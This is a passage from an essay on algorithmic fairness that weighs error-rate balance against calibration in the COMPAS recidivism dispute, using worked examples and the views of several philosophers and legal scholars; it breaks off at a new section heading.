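In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions. Predictive value is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns how the judge treats the defendant, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

In one of her examples, a mother finds a live bat in the house and asks a doctor about her baby. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but recommends the injections anyway because untreated rabies kills. In another, a juror is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John at a criminal trial, but find him liable if Bill sues him. She is equally sure in both cases, but convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than making one pay damages.

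Hellman then asks whether a test that is less accurate for one group is unfair to it. Suppose a professor's exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Hellman thinks we can't say whether this is unfair to men until we know whether their marks are too high or too low. If the exam gives good marks to many men who don't know the material, a well-prepared man can't stand out from them. Neither can a well-prepared woman, as long as whoever reads the marks doesn't know the students' sex, so both have the same complaint that the exam is poor.

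This shows that equal predictive value is not enough for fairness, but it is a weaker reason to set predictive value aside. People act on what they believe, and a court that takes a miscalibrated score at face value in effect sets a harsher threshold for one group. Hellman allows that unequal predictive value affects action indirectly and may sometimes be unfair, but the effect seems fairly direct when a court uses the score to decide whom to lock up.

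### The error ratio as a warning sign

Hellman prefers the error ratio as a measure. Any rule for acting under uncertainty must balance the two kinds of mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security favours the opposite balance, searching many innocent travellers to avoid missing one terrorist.

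Suppose a jury convicts White defendants only when it has no reasonable doubt, but convicts Black defendants whenever guilt is more likely than not. Everyone would call this racial discrimination. Hellman points out that we could equally well describe it in terms of errors, since the jury gives only White defendants the benefit of Blackstone's ratio.

Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a sign of unfairness, not as proof of it. The COMPAS error ratio is about twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones, which likewise seems to suggest that a wrongful flag mattered less when the defendant was Black. Hellman warns that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio also depends on who is being judged. If police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the balance of errors at trial would be very different from the balance among people arrested on strong evidence,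 even under the same standard of proof. In the four-score court example, a single threshold yields ratios of 2.25 and 0.77 because one group has more high-risk members.

Unequal error ratios may be a sign of bad data. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than White ones, arrest records will exaggerate the difference in reoffending. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier wrong. Hellman imagines a parole board that knows that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. If the board keeps them in prison for that reason, it makes them suffer again because of what somebody did to them. She calls this compounding injustice, and better data would not prevent it. She thinks unequal ratios give officials a reason to spend money on checking their data and to hesitate before relying on it, especially when the group has been mistreated in the past.

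This sign tends to appear whenever base rates differ, so it can't distinguish a biased score from an unbiased one. Someone who knows that recorded reoffending differs by race already has both of Hellman's reasons to investigate, without calculating the ratio. She answers that the ratio shows how the difference affects real people. The error rates would show this better, since a ratio doesn't show how many people suffer either error.

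It also matters how one calculates the ratio. Hellman first defines it as the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate, but when she discusses Blackstone she compares numbers of people. For COMPAS this makes little difference, because the ratio is higher for Black defendants either way. In the hiring example, however, the company made 1.67 mistaken hires for each mistaken rejection in the first group and 2 in the second, so a count of people makes it look slightly more lenient with the second group. Dividing the rates gives 1.67 and 0.5, which makes it look much harsher on that group.

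The same thing happens with Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee, which judged men and women equally well. The ratio of its error rates is 1 for both sexes, but the ratio of its numbers of errors is 1.78 for men and 24 for women. Counting errors suits Blackstone's maxim, which is about numbers of people, while comparing rates suits the applicant's complaint, which is about her chances. Anyone who uses the ratio as evidence should say which ratio they mean.

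### Benefits to other members of the group

The legal scholar Aziz Huq objects that this approach covers too few people. Victims of violent crime often belong to the same racial group as the offender, so a score that wrongly flags many Black defendants may also protect many Black residents. Huq would judge the practice by whether it does minorities as a whole more good than harm.

Hellman replies with another exam. An A or a C means about the same for both sexes, but 22 of the 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 well-prepared women. If many jobs are still divided by sex, less skilled men who never took the exam will benefit, because they compete with well-prepared men whose C makes them look less skilled than they are. Hellman expects her readers to agree that this benefit does not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

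That seems right about fairness between the people being scored. It does not settle whether a county should use the score, and Hellman accepts that benefits to others matter morally. Those benefits may also be smaller than Huq's argument suggests. Hellman cites US government figures showing that only 51 per cent of violent victimisations from 2012 to 2015 involved a victim and an offender of the same race.

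### Equal concern

If an error ratio is only a sign, we need a theory of what it indicates. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, propose that unfairness lies in the decision-maker's attitude. In their view, a decision is fair when the person making it cares equally about people from each group, whatever the outcomes. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who treated resentment as a response to someone's lack of goodwill, and on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination by employers.

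On their account, how much a decision-maker minds each kind of error determines the threshold. Suppose an official regards detaining a harmless person as a cost *a* and releasing someone who reoffends as a cost *b*. For a defendant with risk *r*, the expected cost of detention is (1 − *r*)*a* and the expected cost of release is *rb*, so the official will detain when

r > a/(a + b).

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the threshold is 60 per cent. If the official cares only a third as much about harmless people in one group, *a* falls to 1 for that group and the threshold drops to 33 per cent. A defendant from that group with a 50 per cent risk is jailed, while someone from the other group with the same risk is released. The jailed defendant has good reason to resent this, even if the two groups' error rates happen to be equal.

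According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat a difference in error ratios as evidence of unequal concern unless something else explains the difference. Differing base rates will often explain it. In the four-score example, the court applies one threshold to everyone and so shows equal concern by this theory's test, yet the ratios still differ by a factor of three.

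A defender of common thresholds could therefore accept nearly everything in the theory. Although it starts from errors and resentment, it leads to much the same rule that Corbett-Davies and Goel reached by weighing benefits and drawbacks. It also explains why a lower threshold for one group is an insult as well as a waste. But a lack of concern can also show in how evidence is gathered. An official who cares little about a group may tolerate poor evidence about its members, and can then apply a common threshold to unreliable scores with a clear conscience.

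### People who cannot show that they are low-risk

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, state a general principle that helps clarify the disagreement about evidence. Some features of people justify giving them different outcomes, and people who are equal in those features should have the same prospects. For a job, the relevant feature is presumably ability, which supports the applicant's complaint. The relevant feature is less clear for detention. If detention is justified because someone would have reoffended, then people who would not have reoffended should face the same chance of detention in every group. If it is justified by risk, two people who would not have reoffended but have different risks are not equals, and unequal false positive rates may be fair.

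The philosopher David Gray Grant takes the second option and still defends a form of equalized odds. The usual version sorts people by what they later do, but Grant sorts them by whether they qualified for the better treatment at the time of the decision. A patient qualifies for treatment if she has the disease. A defendant qualifies for release if his real chance of reoffending is low enough, even if he later reoffends. Fairness then requires that people who qualify have the same chance of a correct decision in every group, and that the same be true of people who don't qualify.

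Hedden's example of the coins in two rooms is not a counterexample to this version. Each label gives the coin's real chance of landing heads, so a coin labelled 0.6 is more likely than not to land heads. On this version, the prediction of heads is therefore correct even if the coin lands tails. The predictor classifies everyone correctly, so there are no errors to compare between the two rooms.

Real scores, unlike labels on coins, rest on evidence that can mislead. Suppose some prisoners have an actual risk of 20 per cent and should go free, while others have an actual risk of 80 per cent. A parole board knows only which neighborhood each prisoner comes from. In the poor neighborhood, 40 per cent of the prisoners are low-risk, so everybody from there scores 56. In the rich one, 80 per cent are low-risk, so everybody scores 32. The board releases anyone who scores below 50.

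| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners from the poor neighborhood | 200 | 100 |
| Prisoners from the rich neighborhood | 100 | 200 |
| Low-risk prisoners | 160 | 200 |
| of whom kept in prison | 80 (50%) | 40 (20%) |

The score is calibrated in both groups and the board uses one threshold, yet a low-risk member of X is two and a half times as likely to stay in prison as one in the other group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem, which Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble have difficulty proving it.

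Under Grant's version, nobody can measure directly whether a procedure meets the requirement, because nobody can look up a prisoner's real risk. Grant accepts that fairness may be partly hidden from the people trying to achieve it. That position is coherent, but it means that an ordinary error rate, calculated from later arrests, is at best indirect evidence of the unfairness he has in mind. It is also debatable whether a person has a "real" risk apart from what some body of evidence suggests, which is the reference class problem again.

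Lazar and Stone offer a test that is easier to apply. As the encyclopedia summarises it, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its makers could improve it without unreasonably damaging predictions for the advantaged group. They think this is especially serious when past injustice explains why the model works badly for the disadvantaged group, because anyone who endorses the model then helps to keep that injustice going.

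Their principle depends on actual history. They say that such reasons arise from the circumstances and need not hold "in every logically possible world". Hedden's rooms, which have no history, therefore cannot refute it. The principle also covers a narrower set of cases than equal error rates would. In the parole example, the board could interview prisoners from the poor neighborhood and learn who is low-risk, without making anyone else worse off. Albanesi and Vamossy's credit model, which was more accurate for low-income and minority borrowers, is a real example of this kind of improvement.

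When a reversal comes only from a difference in base rates, a model may pass Lazar and Stone's test. In the four-score example, the score ranks people equally well in both groups by AUC, but its error rate is 26 per cent for group A and 23 per cent for group B. Whether the model is "less accurate" for A depends on whether accuracy means AUC or error rate. The word "unreasonably" is also open to interpretation, since people who agree on the principle could still disagree about how much accuracy an advantaged group should give up.

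### How more arrests can improve the figures

Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection about low-risk arrests is harder to answer. In the four-score example, 1,000 extra arrests of low-risk people cut group A's false positive rate below group B's. The court releases all 1,000 and 100 of them reoffend, which raises false negatives from 80 to 180 and lowers the error ratio from 2.25 to 1, much closer to group B's 0.77. Nobody in group A benefits, because the court still detains the same 180 people who would not have reoffended.

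Grant's version faces the same objection if one reads it as a comparison of averages. Suppose police arrest 300 more members of group X from the rich neighborhood, who also come before the parole board. Group X now has 400 low-risk prisoners, of whom the board still wrongly holds 80. The share wrongly held falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the same as in group Y.

One possible reply is to compare only people about whom the court has equally strong evidence. Hellman says the balance of errors should be the same for such people. This removes the effect of extra arrests. But if the evidence is the score, a court with a common threshold already treats everyone with the same score the same way. We would never find such a court unfair by this comparison, so the view would become the one it was meant to replace.

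A better reply is that the predictive measures are just as easy to distort, because every rate depends on who is arrested. The extra arrests also cut group A's false omission rate from 20 to 12.9 per cent. If police brought in 500 more members of group B who score 80, B's predictive value would rise from 67 to 75 per cent, although the court would be detaining 100 more harmless people. The objection is a good reason not to treat equal error rates as a target, because an agency could reach the target by making more arrests, but it is no reason to prefer predictive value.

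### Different thresholds or different evidence

Equalising the errors directly would also mean treating people with the same risk differently. To bring group A's error ratio down to B's 0.77 in the original example, the court would have to release about 138 of the 300 members of A who score 60, while detaining everyone in B with the same score. About 83 of those released would reoffend. A member of B who scores 60 could fairly object that the court applied a harsher threshold to him because of his group, and this kind of complaint matters in Babic and Johnson King's theory.

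Hellman proposes using race to decide which facts should count in estimating someone's risk, not to set different thresholds. She expects that US courts would strike down any thresholds that a government set by race. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among White defendants but not among Black defendants, the score should count it only for White defendants. Arrests for selling drugs may likewise reveal less about Black defendants if police patrol their neighborhoods more heavily.

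She borrows another example, in which a social network looks for fake accounts. An unusual name is a useful sign of a fake among users of European descent, but many Native Americans have unique names. A system that ignores this will flag real Native American users as fakes. Taking account of a name's origin could prevent this without letting more fakes through.

Hellman argues that this use of race may be lawful, because US courts have not applied their strictest test to every racial classification. They have let the census ask about race, and let police follow a victim's description of a suspect that includes race. She made this argument in 2020, and the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions has probably made it harder to win.

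The proposal should appeal to both camps on its merits, because it makes a score more accurate, which Corbett-Davies and Goel want, and helps low-risk people to show that they are low-risk, which is Grant's concern. Better accuracy does not necessarily narrow the difference in error ratios, though Hellman expects it to. Suppose the court in the four-score example learned in advance what nine in ten people at every score would do. Its errors would fall to 18 false positives and 8 false negatives in group A, and to 10 and 13 in group B. The false positive rates would fall from 36 and 14.9 per cent to 3.6 and 1.5 per cent, but the error ratios would still be 2.25 and 0.77.

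## The view that no single measure can settle fairness

Defenders of calibration and critics of unequal errors both look to particular measures for guidance about fairness. Other writers doubt, for different reasons, that any single measure can settle what is fair. Some treat every measure as a clue. Some think the right measure depends on what people have a claim to, and some revise the measures so that they no longer conflict. Others think comparing groups is the wrong place to start.

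### Measures as evidence

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that no criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, because a fair system can break any given criterion and an unfair system can meet it. An auditor treats a criterion as necessary when they call a score unfair for breaking it, and an engineer treats one as sufficient when they make a model satisfy it and then call the model fair.

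Hedden's coin example shows that a fair predictor can have unequal error rates. Fleisher gives an example in which a fair predictor violates calibration, the one criterion that Hedden's predictor had to satisfy. A city must decide which houses to clear of lead paint. Missing a house may poison a child, while treating a house unnecessarily costs little, so the city gives every house the top score of 10 and treats them all. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the score is miscalibrated because a 10 means a higher chance of lead in their houses than in White homeowners' houses, but nobody has reason to complain.

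One could object that a number given to every house is hardly a score. Fleisher's other case avoids this objection but is more contentious. In it, a college deliberately scores Black applicants more generously to redress past injustice, so Black applicants with a 7 are less likely to graduate than White applicants with a 7. Fleisher considers this fair but accepts that many people do not.

To show that equal error rates are not sufficient for fairness, he imagines a college whose software accurately predicts which White applicants will graduate but picks Black applicants at random. By luck, the random picks turn out well enough that the error rates match, but the college has still ignored everything in the Black applicants' files.

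A fairness criterion can be useful even if violating it doesn't prove that a system is unfair and satisfying it doesn't prove that the system is fair. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon do not prove guilt, and a murderer who wore gloves leaves none, but detectives are right to look for them. In the same way, Fleisher says, violating a criterion can be evidence that a system is unfair.

How much a gap between groups raises the probability that a system is unfair depends on how often fair systems would show the same gap. Suppose an auditor thinks a risk score is equally likely to be fair or unfair, and expects a large gap in false positive rates from 90 per cent of unfair scores and 30 per cent of fair ones. If she finds such a gap, the probability that the score is unfair rises from 50 to 75 per cent. But if she knows that the groups' base rates are so far apart that 85 per cent of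 fair scores would also show the gap, the probability rises only to 51 per cent.

Fleisher therefore asks assessors to work out what results a fair system would produce, given the moral principles at stake and what they know about the setting. His example is a credit score that consumers use to judge whether they can afford a loan. To be fair, such a score should mean the same thing for every user. If repayment rates differ between groups, its error rates will differ too, so unequal error rates are not evidence that the score is unfair.

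He reaches a different verdict on COMPAS, where he counts calibration as some evidence of fairness but thinks the gap in false positive rates outweighs it, because the people wrongly flagged may lose their liberty. This is hard to reconcile with the credit example. Base rates differ in Broward County too, so an assessor should expect unequal false positive rates even from a fair score. The harm of detention makes each mistake worse without making the gap stronger evidence that the score is unfair.

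Fleisher answers that a score's fairness depends on the society around it, and that in a just society Black and White people would be rearrested at the same rate. On this view, the gap is evidence of injustice somewhere in the system. But it adds little to what the base rates already show, and it points to policing and poverty at least as much as to the score.

Fleisher also warns against changing the evidence about a system's fairness without making the system fairer, which he calls "news management". For example, a county could equalise COMPAS's false positive rates by raising the scores of White defendants until enough who would not reoffend were flagged, but this would leave Black defendants no better off. He concludes that the criteria are safer as tools for auditing a system than as targets for building one.

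### When the setting decides

Contextualists hold that a criterion can be necessary for fairness, but only in some settings. Error-rate balance might be required in one kind of decision and predictive parity in another. The two would then conflict only if both applied to the same decision. Fleisher, by contrast, holds that violating a criterion does not prove unfairness in any setting.

The most developed version is the principle of fair equality of chances, which Loi and colleagues introduce with an example about exam grades. A fallible grader marks papers from 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, and each paper deserves either an A or a B.

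| | Buddhist students | Muslim students |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 102 | 201 |
| of which got an A | 2 (2%) | 200 (99.5%) |
| Papers that deserve a B | 201 | 102 |
| of which got a B | 200 (99.5%) | 2 (2%) |
| Of the As given, deserved | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |
| Of the Bs given, deserved | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |

Each grade is equally reliable for both groups. But among students who deserve an A, almost all of the Muslim students and almost none of the Buddhist students get one.

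To decide which comparison matters, Loi and colleagues define three quantities. *J* is whatever justifies giving one person more than another, such as need or merit. *U* is the benefit or harm at stake, and *G* is a socially important group, such as a race or sex. A decision rule is fair only if

E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′)

for every level of *j* and every pair of groups. In words, people with equally strong claims should expect the same benefit, whichever group they belong to. Luck that has nothing to do with such groups is allowed. If courts happened to acquit more of the innocent people born on odd dates, the results would be unjust to those convicted, but the procedure would not be unfair in this sense.

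Each rival criterion follows from a different choice of *J* and *U*. If the decision is the benefit and the true outcome justifies it, people with the same outcome must have the same chance of each decision, which is error-rate balance. If the outcome is the benefit and the decision justifies it, people who received the same decision must have the same chance of each outcome, so predictive values and false omission rates must be equal across groups.

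The first reading fits a city that pays families to keep their children in school. If a child deserves the money because they would otherwise leave early, the positives are the children who would leave, and error rates should be equal across the two groups. Suppose 40 of 100 Black children and 20 of 100 White children would leave without the money, and the city helps 80 per cent of these children and 20 per cent of the rest in each group. Then 73 per cent of the Black children who get the money need it, compared with 50 per cent of the White children who get it. Among the children refused, 14 per cent of Black children and 6 per cent of White children will leave early. The city seems to favor White children by these two measures, but Loi and colleagues accept this as a consequence of treating equal need equally.

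In Loi and colleagues' example for the second reading, a company lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars and advises the riskiest drivers not to. They assume that drivers whom the company cleared have a claim to survive, and that those who ignored its warning do not. Survival is the benefit and the company's advice justifies it, so cleared drivers should have the same chance of surviving in every group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose an unusual moral theory to get this result. They expect that better examples exist, but allow that fairness may never require predictive parity.

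Often neither reading fits. A loan helps a borrower who repays but can ruin one who defaults, so the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome, and the principle supports neither criterion. In the COMPAS case, people disagree about whether *J* is a later offence or a high risk, and the principle does not settle this. Where one reading does fit, the group is still disadvantaged by one measure and advantaged by the other, but only one of these disparities counts as unfair.

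Fleisher objects that even within one setting, a fair system can violate the chosen criterion. Suppose the city also wants to redress past wrongs and gives extra help to Black children. The error rates will differ, but he thinks the programme is still fair. Loi and colleagues have a good reply. If past wrongs help to justify the money, they are part of *J*, so two children with equal need may no longer have equal claims. Fleisher would call it ad hoc to say that the setting has changed, but the reply follows from the principle, which defines *J* as whatever justifies the benefit.

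He also suggests giving the money to every child, but this counterexample fails outright because the error rates are the same for both groups. In each group, every child who doesn't need the money gets it, and no child who needs it goes without.

### Rewriting the criteria

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, argues that error-rate balance and predictive parity stop conflicting if assessors compare only similar people. He borrows matching, a method researchers use when they cannot run an experiment. They pair each person in one group with a similar person in the other and compare only the pairs. Beigang's versions of the criteria require equal rates among people who are alike in every relevant respect except, say, their race.

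In the four-score court example, suppose an assessor pairs members of A and B who have the same score. There are enough people for 200 pairs at each of 10, 30 and 60, and 100 pairs at 80.

| | All of A | All of B | Matched members of either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Base rate | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 14.9% | 23.8% |
| False negative rate | 16% | 39.4% | 28.6% |
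| Positive predictive value | 70% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| False omission rate | 20% | 18.6% | 20% |

Matching makes the base rates equal, so the theorems no longer prevent the other rates from being equal, and here every rate is the same for both groups. But the comparison leaves out 300 people from each group. The court detained all 300 from A, 80 of whom were harmless, and released all 300 from B. The reversal still exists among all the people the court judged, but the assessor's matched comparison leaves it out.

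Matching also gives less clear-cut results with real data. In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 pairs from the COMPAS records, each with one Black and one White defendant of the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The gap in false positive rates fell from 22 points to 8, and the gap in predictive values fell from 5 points to 3. Black defendants still had the higher false positive rate. When they matched on broad categories of age and prior convictions instead, the gap in false positive rates was 12.5 points and the gap in predictive values rose to 7.

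These figures describe an unusual group, since half of the closely matched defendants had no prior convictions, compared with 29 per cent of all defendants. The researchers also drew some people several times. The four facts used for matching leave out most of what COMPAS covers, so the remaining gap could come from other differences between the defendants or from the score.

A deeper objection concerns which differences between people are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank that refuses a Black applicant because her income is lower than a White applicant's. A measure that compares only applicants with equal incomes would treat the two as unlike and find no racial disparity. But some philosophers think that low income is part of what it is to belong to a subordinated race. If so, no assessor could vary race while holding everything else constant.

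Loi and colleagues make a similar point without relying on a theory of race. Suppose a program makes more false positive errors about young people, and one ethnic group has more young members. Beigang sees no unfairness to the ethnic group, because age explains the whole gap. Loi and colleagues think the program is unfair to that group even though the bias is about age. Matching can help to answer Beigang's question, which is whether ethnicity made a difference beyond age, but it can't answer theirs, which is whether one ethnic group suffers more of the errors.

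Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, keep error-rate balance and weaken calibration. They use Kleinberg and colleagues' version of error-rate balance, which compares groups' average scores among positives and among negatives. They replace calibration with Spanning, which requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members. If a quarter of a group will reoffend but every member scores above 25 per cent, the scores overstate the group's risk and fail the test.

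In their simplest example, a third of the first group and two thirds of the second are positives. Every positive scores two thirds and every negative scores one third. The average scores for positives and for negatives match across the groups, and the base rates lie within the range, so the score meets both conditions despite the unequal base rates. But it is not calibrated, because everybody who scores two thirds is a positive. Anyone who knew this could use the score to predict perfectly, which no court or bank can do.

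Nielsen and Stewart argue that Spanning preserves a valuable property of calibration. A score that satisfied Spanning for every possible group, including groups of one person, would have to be perfect, because one person's base rate is either 0 or 100 per cent and the only score that spans it is that same number. A looser form of calibration, which requires only that equal scores carry equal risk in each group, lacks this property. A score could meet that looser requirement for every possible group while giving all reoffenders 0 and everybody else 100.

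For ordinary groups and yes-or-no predictions, though, Spanning requires almost nothing. If the only scores are 0 and 1, a group passes if at least one member gets each score. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee, which had equal error rates for men and women, therefore meets both conditions. Its verdict of "qualified" is still far less reliable for women than for men, but under Spanning this gap no longer counts as a failure.

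Nielsen and Stewart consider the worry that a company could satisfy Spanning with a few arbitrary scores. They answer that it could not also guarantee equal error rates without knowing the outcomes. They are right that it could not guarantee exactly equal rates, but if it gave everyone a 0 or a 1 by tossing a coin, it would almost certainly satisfy Spanning and, in large groups, would come very close to equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart rightly do not claim that their two conditions are enough for fairness, since random scores can come so close to meeting both.

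### Whether the practice is just to anyone

Deciding by coin toss would treat groups alike but serve everyone badly. In *The Myth in the Methodology*, Green and Hu (2018) object that statistical comparisons ignore what people are owed regardless of how others fare. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made wrong predictions about reoffending for 36 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of White defendants. Even if every gap between the groups were closed, about a third of the predictions could still be wrong.

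They also ask whether the score serves the right purpose. Judges' aims in sentencing include deterring crime, rehabilitating offenders, punishing them justly and preventing further offences. Only the last of these comes with data suited to machine learning. Giving judges a risk score, even one that is equally accurate for every race, may therefore lead them to put more weight on locking up risky people, a change of policy that no legislature has debated.

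Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of the whole decision process, including the officials and the rules for appeal, and that an algorithm alone is not the kind of thing that can be fair or unfair. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, which many people think is wrong whoever the defendants are.

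His clearest evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges began to use risk assessments when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did, not because the assessments were more biased than the judges. No measure calculated from the scores alone would have shown this difference between judges.

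Comparing how hiring software treats different groups can distract from a worse fault, which is that the software may not work. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested one program that rates applicants from video, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. A program that gave random scores would pass a test of equal error rates, but applicants would still have to go through an assessment that measured nothing about them. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid work, so this burden falls mostly on people applying for such jobs, which can't be seen by comparing groups within one tool.

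Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, warns that algorithms can meet mathematical standards of fairness and still worsen oppression. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, trace the problem to computer scientists' habit of defining a system narrowly and leaving out the society in which people will use it.

These arguments make a strong case that equal measures are not enough, but a weaker one that unequal measures don't matter. If jailing people for their predicted crimes is unjust, it is worse to jail the harmless members of one race twice as often as those of another. Narayanan's Kentucky example itself compares groups at the point where judges set bail. He also credits campaigns against biased algorithms with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a program that rated job applicants and favored men.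 He would keep the measures as warning signs, a view close to Fleisher's, but never as conditions a system must satisfy.

### Choosing a measure as an excuse

If several measures of fairness are legitimate, a company can cite whichever one its system passes. Green and Hu noticed that the impossibility theorems could encourage this, because people could take them to mean that ProPublica was right, that Northpointe was blameless, and that any choice of measure is as good as another. Green and Hu answer that the theorems show only that "there are no easy answers", not that there are no right ones. This is true, but it doesn't explain how to reject a bad choice.

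On Loi and colleagues' account, anyone who defends a measure must say what the benefit is and what justifies it, and other people can dispute both claims. To defend the school programme by its predictive values, the city would have to say that a child's claim to finish school comes from the city's own decision, which few people would accept. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* similarly holds that egalitarian principles should guide the choice of measure. Loi and colleagues concede that their verdicts are only as good as the theory of justice behind them. A company could still pick a convenient theory, but it would have to defend that theory in public.

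Fleisher argues that passing one test does not erase a failure on another, and that a pass is weak evidence of fairness if unfair systems usually pass too. Machine learning often produces calibrated scores without anyone aiming for them. If 90 per cent of fair scores and 80 per cent of unfair ones are calibrated, finding that a score is calibrated raises the probability that it is fair from 50 to only 53 per cent. But Fleisher gives no way to weigh one failure against another. He thinks false positives matter more in court, but Northpointe could claim the opposite without breaking any rule of evidence.

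The rewritten criteria are the easiest to abuse, because an assessor who chooses what to match on also chooses which disparities will disappear from the results. If police arrest Black people more readily than White people, for example, matching defendants on their arrest records will hide part of the resulting disparity.

Insisting on a single measure would not stop a company from arguing for the one that suits it, as Northpointe did. Narayanan argues that no measure can excuse a system, and that democratic politics should settle how much disparity to accept. He gives the example of Amazon, which in 2016 used cost data to choose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery. The chosen areas covered more than twice as large a share of White residents as of Black residents. Narayanan thinks that the public, not scholars with a formula, should decide how far the company must make up for past segregation.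 This would stop experts from presenting a political choice as a statistical one. But a majority may accept a disparity that falls on a minority, and Narayanan himself observes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States.

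## Whom each kind of error harms, and how to weigh the errors

Fewer errors of one kind might make up for more of another, but nobody can tell without knowing what each error does to people. A wrong prediction may send someone to jail or win them a place in a training scheme. It may also have no effect, as when a researcher computes scores that nobody acts on.

### The same flag as punishment or help

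Suppose the court in the four-score example stops detaining the people it flags and offers them drug treatment, housing and job training instead. The predictions stay the same, so group A still has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. Both differences hurt A when a flag led to detention, but now they benefit it. A's harmless members are more likely than B's to get help, even if they did not need it, and B's reoffenders are more than twice as likely as A's to miss help that might have kept them from reoffending.

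Some legal scholars want courts to respond to a high risk of arrest with support. They argue that such risk is largely a product of disadvantage and does not make anyone blameworthy, so it gives the state no reason to punish. If a high score brought support, these scholars would worry less about a higher false positive rate among Black defendants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other writers are also reluctant to judge a score without considering how it is likely to be used.

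*Case Study* (2020) concerns a programme that offers social services to people likely to face another misdemeanour charge. Errors there harm people who would benefit from the services but are left out, so the relevant measure is the false negative rate or the false omission rate. When officials use a score to punish, errors harm people whose risk is overstated, so an assessor should look at false positives.

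The false omission rate is useless when a programme is small. Suppose there are 20 places for each group in the four-score example, and everyone who gets one would otherwise have reoffended. Of the 980 people left out in each group, 480 in A and 310 in B reoffend. The false omission rates are therefore 49 and 32 per cent, almost the same as the base rates, and no division of the 40 places would bring them close together. The false negative rate is easier to balance. If A gets 24 places and B gets 16, the programme reaches nearly 5 per cent of the reoffenders in each group.

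A programme described as supportive may not help. Compulsory treatment takes up time, a missed appointment can send someone back to court, and there is little evidence about which programmes reduce crime. If the services burden people without helping them, being flagged is again a harm, and A's members have the stronger complaint.

### Adding up the errors in Broward County

*Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes that a false positive is bad for a defendant facing jail and a false negative is good. But a missed reoffender may hurt someone. If the victim belongs to the same group as the reoffender, one could count both errors as harms to that group. The COMPAS counts show how much this choice matters.

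By ProPublica's figures, the score wrongly flagged 805 of 3,696 Black defendants (21.8%) and 349 of 2,454 White defendants (14.2%). It missed 532 Black reoffenders and 461 White reoffenders, or 14.4% of all Black defendants and 18.8% of all White defendants. These percentages are lower than the error rates because the denominator is everyone in the group. Since both kinds of error have that denominator, their percentages can be added.

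If a false negative does *w* times as much harm as a false positive, the total harm per hundred defendants is 21.8 + 14.4*w* for Black defendants and 14.2 + 18.8*w* for White defendants. The two totals are equal when *w* is about 1.7.

| How a false negative counts | Harm per 100 Black defendants | Harm per 100 White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| As a benefit, equal in size to the harm of a false positive | 7.4 | −4.6 |
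| Not at all | 21.8 | 14.2 |
| As an equal harm | 36.2 | 33.0 |
| As 1.7 times the harm | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| As 2.6 times the harm | 59.2 | 63.1 |
| As 15 times the harm | 237.7 | 296.0 |

If a false negative benefits the defendant, Black defendants do worse however large the benefit is, because they get fewer false negatives and more false positives. If a false negative counts as a harm to the defendant's group, Black defendants do worse when that harm is less than 1.7 times the harm of a false positive, and White defendants do worse when it is more. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false positive. If we accept those estimates, White defendants would be the disadvantaged group in this second case.

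The tipping point of 1.7 may be too low, because it comes from the data as they stood before Barenstein corrected them, with 998 too many reoffenders. If the extra people were spread evenly among reoffenders of both races, whatever their scores, removing them would raise the tipping point to about 3.3, and the lowest cost estimate would no longer reverse the conclusion.

A court that accepted one of these estimates would have reason to change its threshold. If missing a reoffender is 2.6 times as bad as detaining a harmless person, the court should detain anyone whose risk is above 1 ÷ 3.6, or 28 per cent. That would include many people whom COMPAS labels low risk, since nearly a third of people with that label reoffended. Changing the threshold also changes the errors, and therefore the tipping point. In the four-score example, the tipping point is 1.6 if the court flags people whose risk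 is 60 per cent or higher, but 0.5 if it flags those at 30 per cent or higher. It is therefore misleading to judge the old threshold's errors using a weight that would have led the court to choose a different threshold.

### Who pays for a missed reoffender

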